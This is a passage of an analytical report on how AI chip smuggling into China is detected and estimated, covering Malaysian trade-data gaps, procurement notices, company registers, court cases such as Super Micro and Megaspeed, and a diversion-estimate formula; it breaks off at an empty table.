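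Trade through third countries can create gaps between two countries' figures even when everyone fills in the forms correctly. Customs statisticians usually credit an import to the country of origin, where the goods were made, and an export to the last destination the exporter knew of. Some also record the country of consignment, from which the goods were sent. Suppose a factory in Malaysia sells servers to a trader in Singapore, who sends them on to China. Malaysia may record an export to Singapore, while China records an import from Malaysia. Singapore and Hong Kong publish figures on their re-exports, so a researcher can check whether either sent enough servers to China to explain the gap. Even if one of them did, the shipments could still have broken US rules.

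The origin rule can also hide diversion. If a smuggler flies a Taiwanese-made server from Kuala Lumpur to China and the importer truthfully declares its origin, China may record the import as coming from Taiwan. The server then doesn't add to China's recorded imports from Malaysia or to the gap. Diversion can also go unrecorded because many countries leave goods that only pass through them out of their trade statistics. In the June seizure, for example, the servers were in the airport's free trade zone, waiting to leave for another Asian country.

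The best check is probably to look at earlier years and other goods. If the gap comes from differences in how the two countries record trade, it should also appear before October 2022 and in products that nobody needs to smuggle, such as laptops. A gap that opened only after the controls, and only for expensive servers, would be much harder to explain innocently. Researchers need to compare individual years because a long-run total can be misleading. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Customs-BoP Gap Is Not a Customs Problem* calculates that the gap in US–China trade was just 1.3% over 2018–24, but says this figure hides a sharp break in the pattern. It adds that trade through Hong Kong used to push American import figures above China's reported exports.

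Juniewicz calls the Malaysian data "consistent with" smuggling, and trade totals alone can't show much more than that. Other evidence supports a smuggling route through Malaysia. In November 2026 the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte matched the serial numbers of servers with banned Nvidia chips, reportedly found in Shanghai, to shipments it had made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). This shows how some servers may have travelled, but it is weak evidence about the remaining billions of dollars in the trade data.

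The Malaysian government may not have the records to settle the matter. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that, in December, a minister said the authorities lacked proper records on the country's chip customers. The US government has already acted on its suspicions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), extended licensing to Malaysia and four other countries, citing their "higher-than-normal risk of diversion".

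Even if smuggled servers made up the entire $3.2 billion gap, they would not account for most of Malaysia's server imports. The gap covers two years and is half the value of what Taiwan shipped to Malaysia in the first four months of 2025. Many of the other servers are probably still in Malaysia or left lawfully, although some may have gone to China without appearing in either country's server figures.

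### Estimating every country's share

The AI Chip Imports explorer, which Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz introduced in October 2026, also uses customs data. Epoch AI takes its shares of 72% for the United States and about 10% for China from the explorer, which leaves about 18% for all other countries.

To estimate how many chips a country keeps, a researcher adds its imports to its domestic production and subtracts its exports. Subtracting exports avoids counting the same chip more than once when it crosses several borders. If Taiwan sends a chip to Mexico, where a factory builds it into a server for Texas, a researcher who adds up imports alone will count it twice. The researcher also has to convert dollars into computing power. Newer chips generally deliver more computation per dollar, so a billion dollars of imports in 2026 represents more computing power than a billion dollars in 2022.

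Figures for domestic production have to come from other sources, because a chip that Huawei has made in China and installs there never crosses a border. Epoch AI's separate database of chip sales covers Huawei and another Chinese designer, Cambricon, as well as the big American companies, but Epoch AI says that companies do not disclose exact sales for most chips. For Nvidia and AMD, its researchers start from the revenue that the companies report to investors. The 10% for China therefore combines declared trade with estimated domestic production.

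China's true share could be higher because of smuggling. In April 2026, Epoch AI's median estimate was that roughly a third of China's total computing power had been smuggled. If the explorer's sources missed all of it, a recorded share of 10% would mean a true share of about 14%. The real error is probably smaller, since some diverted servers do appear in customs records, as the Malaysian case suggests. The United States would remain far ahead in either case.

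*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) counted known AI supercomputers instead of imports and found a similar distribution, with the United States holding about 75% of their total performance and China 15%. The difference between this 15% and the 10% above does not necessarily mean that China's share has fallen, because one study measured the supercomputers its researchers could find and the other measured chips added since 2022. The two studies are also not fully independent, as Epoch AI maintains both datasets. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's data on computing clusters, warned that the Chinese figures cover only verified systems and should be read as a lower bound.

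These shares are by location, not by owner. Epoch AI also estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That is almost the same as the 72% located in the United States, but the two figures cover different sets of chips. Chips that Microsoft installs in Malaysia count towards the first figure but not the second. Neither figure shows who uses the chips. A server in Johor counts towards Malaysia's share whether a local bank or a company in Shenzhen rents it.

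## What do tenders, shipping records and company registers reveal?

Customs totals don't identify buyers, but procurement notices can. Chinese universities, research institutes and even military units often publish these notices, because public bodies in China generally have to advertise large purchases and announce who won the contract. Many of the notices name Nvidia chips by model. An investigator can look up the supplier in a company register and then search trade records for the shipment that brought the chips to China, though that search usually fails.

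### From a purchase notice to an owner

In October 2026 the management school of Northwestern Polytechnical University, in Xi'an, bought two H200 chips for 874,700 yuan, or about $123,000. The university does research on military aircraft and missiles and has been on the US Entity List since 2001. *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026), a Reuters investigation, found the purchase in a record on the university's own website. (The PLA is the People's Liberation Army, China's military.) The record shows the buyer, seller, chip, quantity and price, but not where the seller got the chips. The seller is a Chinese company for which Reuters could find no contact details.

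A purchase can produce several documents. In a tender, the buyer lists the equipment it wants and invites bids. The award notice gives the winner and the price. The best evidence of delivery is an acceptance report, which the buyer signs after inspecting the goods, but few buyers publish one.

The investigator next looks up the seller in China's company register, which lists shareholders, capital and line of business. Every company has an 18-character code that stays the same when its name changes, which helps investigators track suppliers that change a lot. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an announcement from an American company that sells Chinese corporate data, describes firms that switched from food trading to GPU distribution in a day. It also describes firms with a single employee that existed only to bid for one blacklisted buyer.

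Registered ownership can mislead. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* looked at Rithmax, a server company whose registered owners are investment funds of the Xiamen local government. Its registration papers list phone numbers also used by subsidiaries of Inspur, a server maker on the Entity List. At least 22 inventors on its patent applications share names with inventors at another Inspur subsidiary. So many matches are unlikely to be chance and suggest shared staff or origins, but they don't prove that Inspur controls Rithmax. Neither company replied to questions.

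To trace individual shipments, investigators use commercial data firms, which sell customs declarations from some countries, including Vietnam. Unlike national totals, these declarations name the exporter and the consignee and describe the goods in the trader's own words, so a researcher can search for "H100". *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), by the investigative group All Eyes on Wagner, used such declarations to identify six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060 and bound for two Chinese companies. One trail led through Taiwan and a Vietnamese company to a company in Suzhou with nearly the same name. Similar names are a good reason to check company registers for a common owner.

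Searching declarations finds smugglers only if they describe their shipments accurately, because a declaration records what the trader says is in a box and who will receive it. The consignee may be a freight agent, and a search for "H100" would miss the 30 servers that Malaysian customs intercepted, which were labelled as electric components.

Investigators can rarely link a tender to a shipping record. A university's supplier may have bought from another Chinese trader, who bought from an importer, and none of them has to publish anything. Baptista found little information about where the processors had come from. In a study of contracts at Tsinghua University in Beijing, WireScreen (2026) drew no conclusion about how the suppliers had obtained the equipment. An investigator can make the link if the supplier, or a sister company, is named as the consignee on a foreign declaration. A serial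 number can also connect the records, as it did for Gigabyte's servers. Without one of these, the investigator may know both ends of a supply chain but cannot prove that they are connected.

### What the main studies found

Researchers have used such records to track chips for several years. In August 2024 C4ADS, working with the New York Times, reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted chips. It also found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers with restricted chips from Taiwan and had sent similar hardware to Beijing. Reuters had already found ten Chinese institutions that got restricted chips inside Super Micro, Dell and Gigabyte servers, according to TechNode's *Super Micro, Dell and Gigabyte suspected of illegally exporting advanced Nvidia chips* (2024).

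Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) focuses on the military. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026) covers thousands of PLA requests from 2023 and 2024. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, extends this work to 2026 and highlights the evidence on chips. The table compares the results of both papers with those of the other large studies, including a C4ADS investigation from September 2026.

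| Study | Published | Records | Period covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4ADS with the New York Times | August 2024 | Over 100,000 procurement documents | After October 2022 | 12 state-affiliated buyers |
| McFaul and Bresnick | April 2026 | Thousands of PLA documents | 2023–26 | Hundreds of requests for advanced US-designed AI hardware |
| WireScreen, on the PLA | June 2026 | Over 3,800 military and government records | 2019–25 | Over 540 records naming AI chips by model; 374 companies mapped |
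| WireScreen, on Tsinghua | June 2026 | Public procurement records | November 2025 to May 2026 | 54 procurements |
| C4ADS, on universities | September 2026 | Procurement contracts | July 2025 to mid-January 2026 | At least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million |
| C4ADS, on shipments | September 2026 | South-East Asian trade data | 2023–25 | 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth $13.4 million |
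| Baptista | November 2026 | 26 procurement and corporate records | 2026 | Universities and institutes buying or renting restricted chips |

Adding these rows together could count the same contract two or three times, because the researchers searched overlapping sets of public notices, in some cases for overlapping periods.

Press accounts of WireScreen's PLA report give different totals because they count different things. WireScreen counts more than 540 records that name an AI chip by model. The Wire China, a magazine with the same founder as WireScreen, reports in *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* that military units sought specific models 540 times. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) reports more than 500 instances in which units sought Nvidia chips by name or technical specification. WireScreen's own wording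 is the safest to use.

Even that figure is not a count of banned purchases. WireScreen found the A100 in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. The total is 322 records, or fewer if some name two models. The period covered starts in 2019, three years before the first controls. WireScreen dates the 70 A800 records to the roughly twelve months when Nvidia could still sell that chip to ordinary Chinese customers, although buyers on the Entity List needed a licence even then.

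Some procurement records are most useful for showing what the buyer wants the hardware for, a detail no customs record would contain. McFaul and Bresnick report that in May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s for electromagnetic and infrared modelling with the help of Chinese language models. According to the Times, a military cyber unit wanted four A100 servers in January 2024 and specified that they must run hashcat, a program for cracking passwords.

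The evidence behind C4ADS's figure of 56 chips is uneven, because the word "procured" covers both awarded contracts and requests for which no supplier had been chosen. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, a C4ADS fact sheet on the investigation, gives four examples. In one, a state research institute awarded a contract that included four A100s. In another, Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800s but had not yet chosen a supplier. The other two are a hospital's order for network and server equipment and a university's order for a facial recognition server, and neither entry names a restricted AI chip. Only the research institute example therefore shows an awarded contract for a restricted AI chip, though the full list may be stronger than these examples.

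### Did the chips arrive?

A tender is evidence that someone wanted a chip, and an award is evidence that a supplier agreed to provide it, but neither proves that the chip was delivered. John Costello, who wrote the WireScreen report, told the Times that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that US technology was equipping the Chinese military. The records don't support a claim that strong because, according to the same article, they don't document final delivery.

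There are reasons to think many awards do end in delivery. According to Baptista, Chinese law requires public buyers to check that a supplier can fulfil an order before they announce the winner. Suppliers also keep bidding, which would be odd if they could never find the goods. Gigabyte's serial numbers are independent evidence that servers with banned chips reach China.

But some purchases fail. Costello told the Times that the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a military research institute, could not complete some of its tenders for American AI technology after the 2022 and 2023 controls, and had to list them again in another form. These failures are evidence that the controls hindered buyers. One unmet need may also produce two or three notices, so a count of requests can rise because chips are harder to get.

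A later government action can strengthen a case without proving it. In 2022 the company Sitonholy won a contract worth 780,000 yuan to supply accelerators to a PLA cyber unit in Guangdong. The Wire China could not establish whether it delivered them. In 2024 the US Commerce Department blacklisted Sitonholy for acquiring American goods for the Chinese military. The blacklisting makes delivery more believable, but the department may have been responding to other deals.

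Proof of delivery would not settle whether anyone broke the law, but the likelihood depends heavily on the model of chip. Wuhan University of Technology bought four A100s in 2026 for 344,000 yuan, or about $12,000 each. Nvidia sold A100s in China until the autumn of 2022, so these could be old stock or second-hand. Shenzhen University bought three H100s in September for 769,800 yuan. Those are harder to explain that way, because the H100 had barely begun to ship when the controls took effect.

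The H200 has become a less reliable clue to smuggling. The Wire China reports that a Commerce Department official testified in July 2026 that a small number of H200 sales to China had gone through. Northwestern Polytechnical's two chips could have entered the country under a licence for one of those sales. The sale to the university would still have needed its own permission, which BIS normally denies to buyers on the Entity List. Without it, the offender would be a reseller inside China, not a smuggler.

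### Small finds and large totals

The outright purchases that Baptista itemises total 20 chips. C4ADS's 50 shipments averaged $268,000 each, roughly the price of one AI server. At the prices implied by the two Malaysian seizures, about $22,000 to $51,000 per chip, the shipments would have held about 260 to 600 chips in total. Adding the 56 chips from the university contracts brings the C4ADS total to less than 700. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled through 2025, about a thousand times the C4ADS total.

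C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, since it counted only chips that the documents explicitly mention. That is surely right, but it doesn't show how many chips were missed. The main reason for the undercount is that a private company can order ten thousand chips without posting a notice, and internet companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance run some of China's largest computing systems. Procurement records are a sample of purchases by universities, institutes and the military. The sums reach billions of dollars only when searches of company registers lead to a very large importer, such as Megaspeed of Singapore.

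Analysts can also overcount chips, because a developer can write any number into an investment plan and may have an interest in a large one. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that Bloomberg found plans for these data centres, in western China, in investment papers and tenders. Counting the plans as purchases would give more than a hundred times as many chips as C4ADS found in its university contracts and shipments combined.

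The records are much better evidence of who is buying than of how much China has. For some purposes the buyer matters more, and a small order from a cyber unit may be more important than a large one from a video app. An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that it was silly to suggest the PLA relied on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs", and the company told the Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more. Nvidia is right that purchases on this scale could not train a leading model. But four servers are enough to crack passwords, and sixteen H100s are plenty to run a language model that someone else has trained.

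Rental further weakens the link between purchases and use. In January 2026 Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school signed two seven-month contracts, each for access to a server with eight H200s. Each contract cost about 441,000 yuan, almost exactly what the university's management school later paid for a single H200.

### Fading sources

The simplest way for buyers to make chips harder to spot in their notices is to include them in a larger order. In late 2022 a PLA signals intelligence unit in Nanjing awarded a building contract worth 2.56 million yuan, and The Wire China found four Nvidia workstations among the required deliverables. C4ADS reports that universities also often include restricted chips in large orders with many products and vendors.

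According to WireScreen, military buyers also frequently asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands such as Sugon or Inspur, so that the transaction looks like a purchase of domestic equipment. An analyst can still spot the American chip if the specifications name it, but a keyword search will miss it if the notice gives only the server's brand. Other buyers ask for chips that match Nvidia's specifications without naming the company, which also allows a Chinese substitute.

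Some notices omit the buyer's name. The Wire China treats a redacted name as a sign of a sensitive, state-controlled organisation, and an unnamed university as a likely military school. These guesses are sensible, but an analyst can't check a hidden name against the Entity List.

All this makes trends hard to interpret. If mentions of the H100 fall next year, the PLA may have bought fewer, switched to Huawei's chips, rented more computing power, or started writing vaguer notices.

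Publicity could speed up the decline. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2023 that studies by American think tanks had helped prompt Beijing to restrict foreign access to Chinese databases. It is harder to show that an office deleted a particular notice because a foreigner had written about it, since websites drop old pages for many reasons. Some institutions also continue to publish revealing notices. More than two years after C4ADS and the New York Times publicised their method, a blacklisted university was still mentioning the H200 on its own website. Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026), quoting CNN, says at least six blacklisted universities have reported such purchases. Perhaps the staff who post the notices worry more about Chinese auditors than about scrutiny from the United States.

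Careful investigators save a dated copy of each notice before they publish, but readers may not be able to see it. C4ADS's fact sheet cites the organisation's own data, which is available on request. In *China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips*, Burgiss (2025) links to records that only subscribers to his employer's platform can open.

### The risk of naming innocent firms

These records can make an innocent company look guilty. The Wire China compared Nvidia's list of partners in China with procurement records and found at least 23 partners that had won contracts since 2022 to supply blacklisted or military-linked bodies. The records did not show that every deal included Nvidia products. One of the firms, Shandong Yiran Information Technology, told the magazine that none of its contracts with military buyers had included any, so it may have sold them something else.

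Even a sale of Nvidia goods may be lawful. Companies in China can sell some weaker chips to blacklisted universities if the chips are made outside the United States and contain few enough controlled inputs. CSET counted at least 27 Nvidia products in 2023 that needed no licence for sale in China. The first step is therefore to identify the exact chip model, which isn't possible from a notice that lists only "Nvidia server".

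Another common defence is that the chips were old stock. Reuters named 11 sellers of restricted chips in 2024 but could not determine whether they had used stockpiles from before the rules were tightened in November 2023, according to *Tech war*, a repost of the story. Nvidia said at the time that the tenders did not indicate that any of its partners had broken the rules. C4ADS points out that the supplier of the research institute's four A100s was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an authorised distributor would also have needed a licence to bring new A100s into China.

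Trade records can also be misread, because a Vietnamese company that imports electronics from Taiwan and exports electronics to China may be either passing goods along or manufacturing them. Iyoha, Malesky and colleagues developed a measure to separate the two, using individual transactions from Vietnam during the US–China tariff dispute of 2018–19. The distinction could decide whether there is a case at all when a declaration says only "server". It makes little legal difference for an H100, because exporting one to China requires an American licence regardless of who assembled the server.

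The Wire China asked the suppliers on its list for comment, much as Conflict Armament Research does with manufacturers, and two replied. A company's failure to reply is not evidence against it, particularly if it has one employee and no listed phone number.

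## How are AI chips diverted, and how were the known cases found?

Court papers can show details of a diversion that tenders and trade records leave out, such as what the buyer told the supplier and what the people involved wrote to each other. The United States is the main source of these papers. In a joint statement of 16 November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 people charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

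Most of what prosecutors have described is still unproven. A US grand jury approves an indictment after hearing only the prosecution's evidence. A guilty plea settles the case only against the person who enters it. Being placed on the Entity List is not a finding of guilt.

### False buyers and false papers

In the simplest pattern, a company outside China orders servers and claims that it, or a customer in a permitted country, will use them. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a case against three people accused of trying to buy servers for China. The authorities say that one of them ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, and that 600 of these contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. The group allegedly faked end-user certificates and invented buyers in Thailand. A company's compliance controls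 stopped the order, and a second order, for 500 servers, also failed. In 2024, one of the three allegedly told another to delete every mention of China from a sales pitch.

In a Florida case, prosecutors say that two men created a fake property company in Tampa and used it to send 400 Nvidia A100s to China, through Thailand and Malaysia, between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, one of ten supercomputers with H100s and one of 50 H200s. An outsider checking a company register would have seen only a property company, and would have needed an order or a shipping document to link it to Nvidia.

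Smugglers can also misdescribe the goods. Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025. The Justice Department said shipping papers in the case had misclassified the goods and hidden who would receive them. Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s from this case that probably reached China, according to the plea deal.

The California case of October 2026 is much larger, but nobody had been convicted when prosecutors announced it. In the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026), prosecutors accuse Greg Lui, who owns a technology company near Los Angeles, of using false paperwork and shipments through third countries to smuggle more than $300 million of servers to China. An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold the equipment to the Chinese government, a more serious claim than selling it to somebody in China.

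Outsiders would have had trouble finding these shipments. The US government keeps individual export declarations confidential, so nobody can search them the way All Eyes on Wagner searched Vietnam's. An investigator might have found the servers in the import records of a country along the route, but only if that country's records were for sale and the importer had described the goods honestly.

Some countries prosecute buyers for lying to the supplier rather than for the export itself. Singapore, for example, does not enforce other countries' export controls, but it does prosecute fraud. In *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed* (2026), the country's Ministry of Home Affairs reports charges against four people and four companies between February 2025 and July 2026, for offences including fraud by false representation in buying servers. A researcher who searched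 only for export control cases would miss these charges.

### Super Micro and the dummy servers

The largest case to reach a court involves servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro. Prosecutors filed a sealed indictment on 17 March 2026 and unsealed it two days later, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). They charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. Starting in about October 2023, the three allegedly conspired to send servers to China without licences. The official buyer was a South-East Asian company, named "Company-1" in the indictment, which allegedly bought about $2.5 billion of servers and passed them on.

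Epoch AI points out that the only servers prosecutors explicitly say reached China were $510 million worth in April and May 2025, although news reports often describe the whole $2.5 billion as smuggled. Prosecutors also allege that Company-1 could not have stored or used everything it bought, and that "most of the servers" it ordered for the defendants went to China. Epoch AI therefore uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion in its model.

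The case also shows how inspections can fail. According to the indictment, Sun helped set up dummy servers in December 2025 and lied to a Commerce Department officer who had come to inspect the real ones, which were already in China. Even a genuine inspection only shows where equipment is on the day of the visit. Epoch AI quotes a press account of a $120 million order, arranged by a broker called William, that was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to check the installation, but Epoch AI still lists William's chips among the alleged diversions.

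AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. His plea makes the prosecutors' account more credible, but a court has not yet decided whether Liaw led the scheme. Liaw pleaded not guilty in April and is due to stand trial in March 2027.

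Super Micro is not a defendant, and its chief executive has called the company a victim. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that a board inquiry found no evidence that current senior managers knew about the alleged scheme or that the company sold controlled products to banned buyers. The investigators reviewed the transactions in the indictment and a selection of other customers. An earlier internal inquiry looked at 11 export transactions in 2024 and also found no sign of diversion, although prosecutors say the scheme was already running by then. The board inquiry may have been more thorough, but the company has published few details.

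What first alerted the authorities has not been made public. Epoch AI notes that BIS had put a hold on shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment. Press reports had already shown that Super Micro servers were reaching China, but they did not identify Company-1. Reuters found restricted chips inside Super Micro servers in Chinese tenders in 2024, and in July 2025 the Financial Times reported that Super Micro's servers were popular on China's black market.

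### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quotes. The shipments contained at least 136,000 processors. Nvidia's inspectors counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, which left about 50,000 unaccounted for.

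A cloud company can lawfully own more chips than it has installed, for instance while it waits for a data centre to be finished. In December 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware, but it did not say how many chips were there. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the 50,000 chips went to China.

Later Bloomberg reporting raised doubts about Nvidia's checks. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, relays that Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data centre operators, two of which said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia had also told the officials how many chips Megaspeed bought through hardware partners, but its count was 50,000 too low. The reporting does not establish that these were the same 50,000 chips, but if they were, Nvidia's inspectors could have found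 everything on their list and still missed them.

Nvidia says it banned all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025 and has since sent only parts and replacements, with the Commerce Department's permission. But Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg, using Malaysian trade records, found that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 Nvidia GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. At around $45,000 each, these are unlikely to have been spare parts. Megaspeed may have bought them from another company.

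C4ADS investigated Megaspeed's ownership and found a web of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent company is Chinese, US rules would have required a licence for the chips even if they had all stayed in Malaysia. But an owner with ties to China isn't necessarily a Chinese parent company, so the finding doesn't establish whether this rule applied.

Governments were investigating Megaspeed before the press wrote about it. The US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, after what it calls "proactive monitoring" turned up suspicious activity. Singapore began its own in February 2025, into whether servers declared for Malaysia had gone elsewhere. Singapore's authorities say they learned of the US interest only on 24 June 2025, when US agents inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang.

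In February 2026 Singapore's police concluded that there was too little evidence that she had committed an offence over the declarations. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role, and they issued a warning and barred her from returning. Their investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues. The police had also wanted information from Super Micro, which the ministry says provided "limited cooperation". Epoch AI nevertheless thinks that Megaspeed and Company-1 are different companies, so the two cases probably do not involve the same servers.

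The case became a political scandal in the autumn of 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang (no relation). China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) cites a New York Times report that US intelligence agencies believed she was passing information to Beijing. China's embassy called the allegations groundless, and Singapore says it did not investigate her for espionage.

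Much of the argument in Washington was about why the US government took so long to act. Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the Commerce Department halted its investigation after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. But the Commerce and Justice Departments say in their joint statement that the Justice Department took the lead after the June 2025 inspection, and they confirm that the criminal investigation is still open.

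On 23 November BIS announced that it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. BIS based its decision on a "significant risk" of involvement in diversion and did not state that any had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). Senator Pete Ricketts, who had pushed for the listing, said that the Commerce Department still had to explain the delay (Stanciuc, *US blacklists Megaspeed*, 2026).

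Megaspeed denies breaking any rules. In December 2025 it said that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers. According to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026), it has since hired an American law firm to inventory all its chips. Nvidia says that the diversion claims were "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year", but the Justice Department evidently still considers the matter open.

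Anyone who bought Malaysian trade data could have noticed earlier that a new company was importing billions of dollars of servers. The data would not have shown how many of the servers were installed, because the count of 86,000 came from Nvidia.

### Huawei's dies from TSMC

Huawei obtained AI hardware without buying finished Nvidia chips. It designs its own AI processors, called Ascend, but since September 2020 US rules have barred TSMC from making chips for it without a licence. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart, found a die (the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits) made by TSMC inside an Ascend 910B.

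Reuters reported that TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, because a chip Sophgo had ordered matched the one in Huawei's processor. The match suggested that Sophgo had ordered the chips on Huawei's behalf. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020 and was cooperating with the US authorities. The US added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

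In March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported, citing government sources, that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies. That would be enough for about a million of Huawei's newer Ascend 910C processors, which use two dies each. Epoch AI's table of diversion cases does not include the dies because it covers only chips that smugglers diverted after manufacture.

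Customs records would have been little help here. A shipment of dies from Taiwan to a Chinese chip designer looks like ordinary trade, and the customs code does not show whose design is on the silicon. TechInsights needed the processor itself, as Conflict Armament Research needs missile wreckage. TechInsights could get a processor because Huawei sells the Ascend line.

The US responded by making manufacturers check more carefully. Since January 2025, they have had to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted unless specified conditions are met. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave designers in places where AI chips need a licence fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

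### What exposed each case

The table includes one of the Malaysian customs seizures for comparison. The amounts are allegations unless the defendant has pleaded guilty.

| Case | Amount | Legal status | What first exposed it | Could public records have shown it earlier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion of servers to Company-1, $510 million expressly to China | One guilty plea; Liaw's trial due March 2027 | Not public; BIS held shipments before the indictment | In part: tenders showed servers in China, but not the route |
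| Megaspeed | About 50,000 processors unaccounted for | Criminal investigation; Entity List | Commerce Department monitoring, 2024 | In part: trade data showed the imports, but not what was installed |
| California | Over $300 million of servers | Indictment, October 2026 | Not known; the FBI investigated | Unlikely, given the false paperwork |
| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s | Guilty pleas, October 2025 | Not known | Unlikely, given the false paperwork |
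| Florida | 400 A100s | Prosecution | Not known | Only the existence of the front company |
| Fake Thai buyers | Orders for 750 and 500 servers, both failed | Three people accused, March 2026 | A company's compliance controls stopped the first order | No, since nothing was shipped |
| Malaysian seizure | 30 servers worth $12.2 million | Seizure, October 2026 | Customs | No: the papers described electric components |
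| Huawei and TSMC | Over two million dies | Sophgo on the Entity List | TechInsights took a processor apart | No |

None of these cases is known to have started with a tender or a trade record. Open sources were more useful later, when Bloomberg used Malaysian trade records to measure Megaspeed's imports and C4ADS examined the company's owners. But the table is biased towards official discoveries because most of its cases come from prosecutors. C4ADS found its 50 shipments through trade data, but they are missing from the table because no court case is known to have followed.

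No informant or bank appears in the table either, but informants or banks could have started the cases whose origin is unknown. Prosecutors often protect informants, and US banks are not allowed to disclose the reports of suspicious payments they send to the government.

Nvidia says that its own checks have led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers. It also argues that diverting large systems is "a recipe for failure" because it doesn't service or support diverted systems. The failed Thai orders show that checks by companies in the supply chain can work. But *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reports that US officials have found gaps in Nvidia's due diligence, and the lack of support evidently didn't deter the buyers in the Super Micro case.

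Court cases also lag behind the smuggling. The alleged Super Micro scheme began about 29 months before the indictment, and a defence lawyer whom Gerut interviewed said that most such investigations take years. The cases that became public in 2026 therefore mostly describe smuggling from 2023 to 2025.

Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100 equivalents in Epoch AI's table of alleged diversions. If Megaspeed's law firm found all the missing chips in its warehouses, the total would fall by almost 40%.

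## How can unseen smuggling be estimated?

The alleged diversions that Epoch AI lists for 2024 and 2025 add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The real total could be higher, because smugglers have surely moved chips that nobody noticed, or lower, because most of the allegations are unproven and some of the chips may never have reached China. To estimate it, a researcher has to subtract false or failed cases and add unseen ones, and there is very little direct evidence on how much to add.

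Epoch AI's April 2026 model estimates total chip smuggling into China in two ways. One starts from chips leaving lawful supply chains outside China (diversion), and the other from sellers inside China (resale). Every smuggled chip has to go through both steps, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

### Starting from the known cases

The diversion estimate is, at its simplest, one line of arithmetic:

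smuggled total = alleged total × share of allegations that hold up ÷ detection rate

The detection rate is the share of all diversion that becomes publicly known. If a quarter of it becomes known, the true total is four times the known amount. Epoch AI assumes that about 80% of what is alleged is accurate, with a 90% range of 61% to 94%, and that the detection rate is most likely around 25%. The formula gives these totals for three detection rates:

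| Detection rate | Calculation | Smuggled total (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
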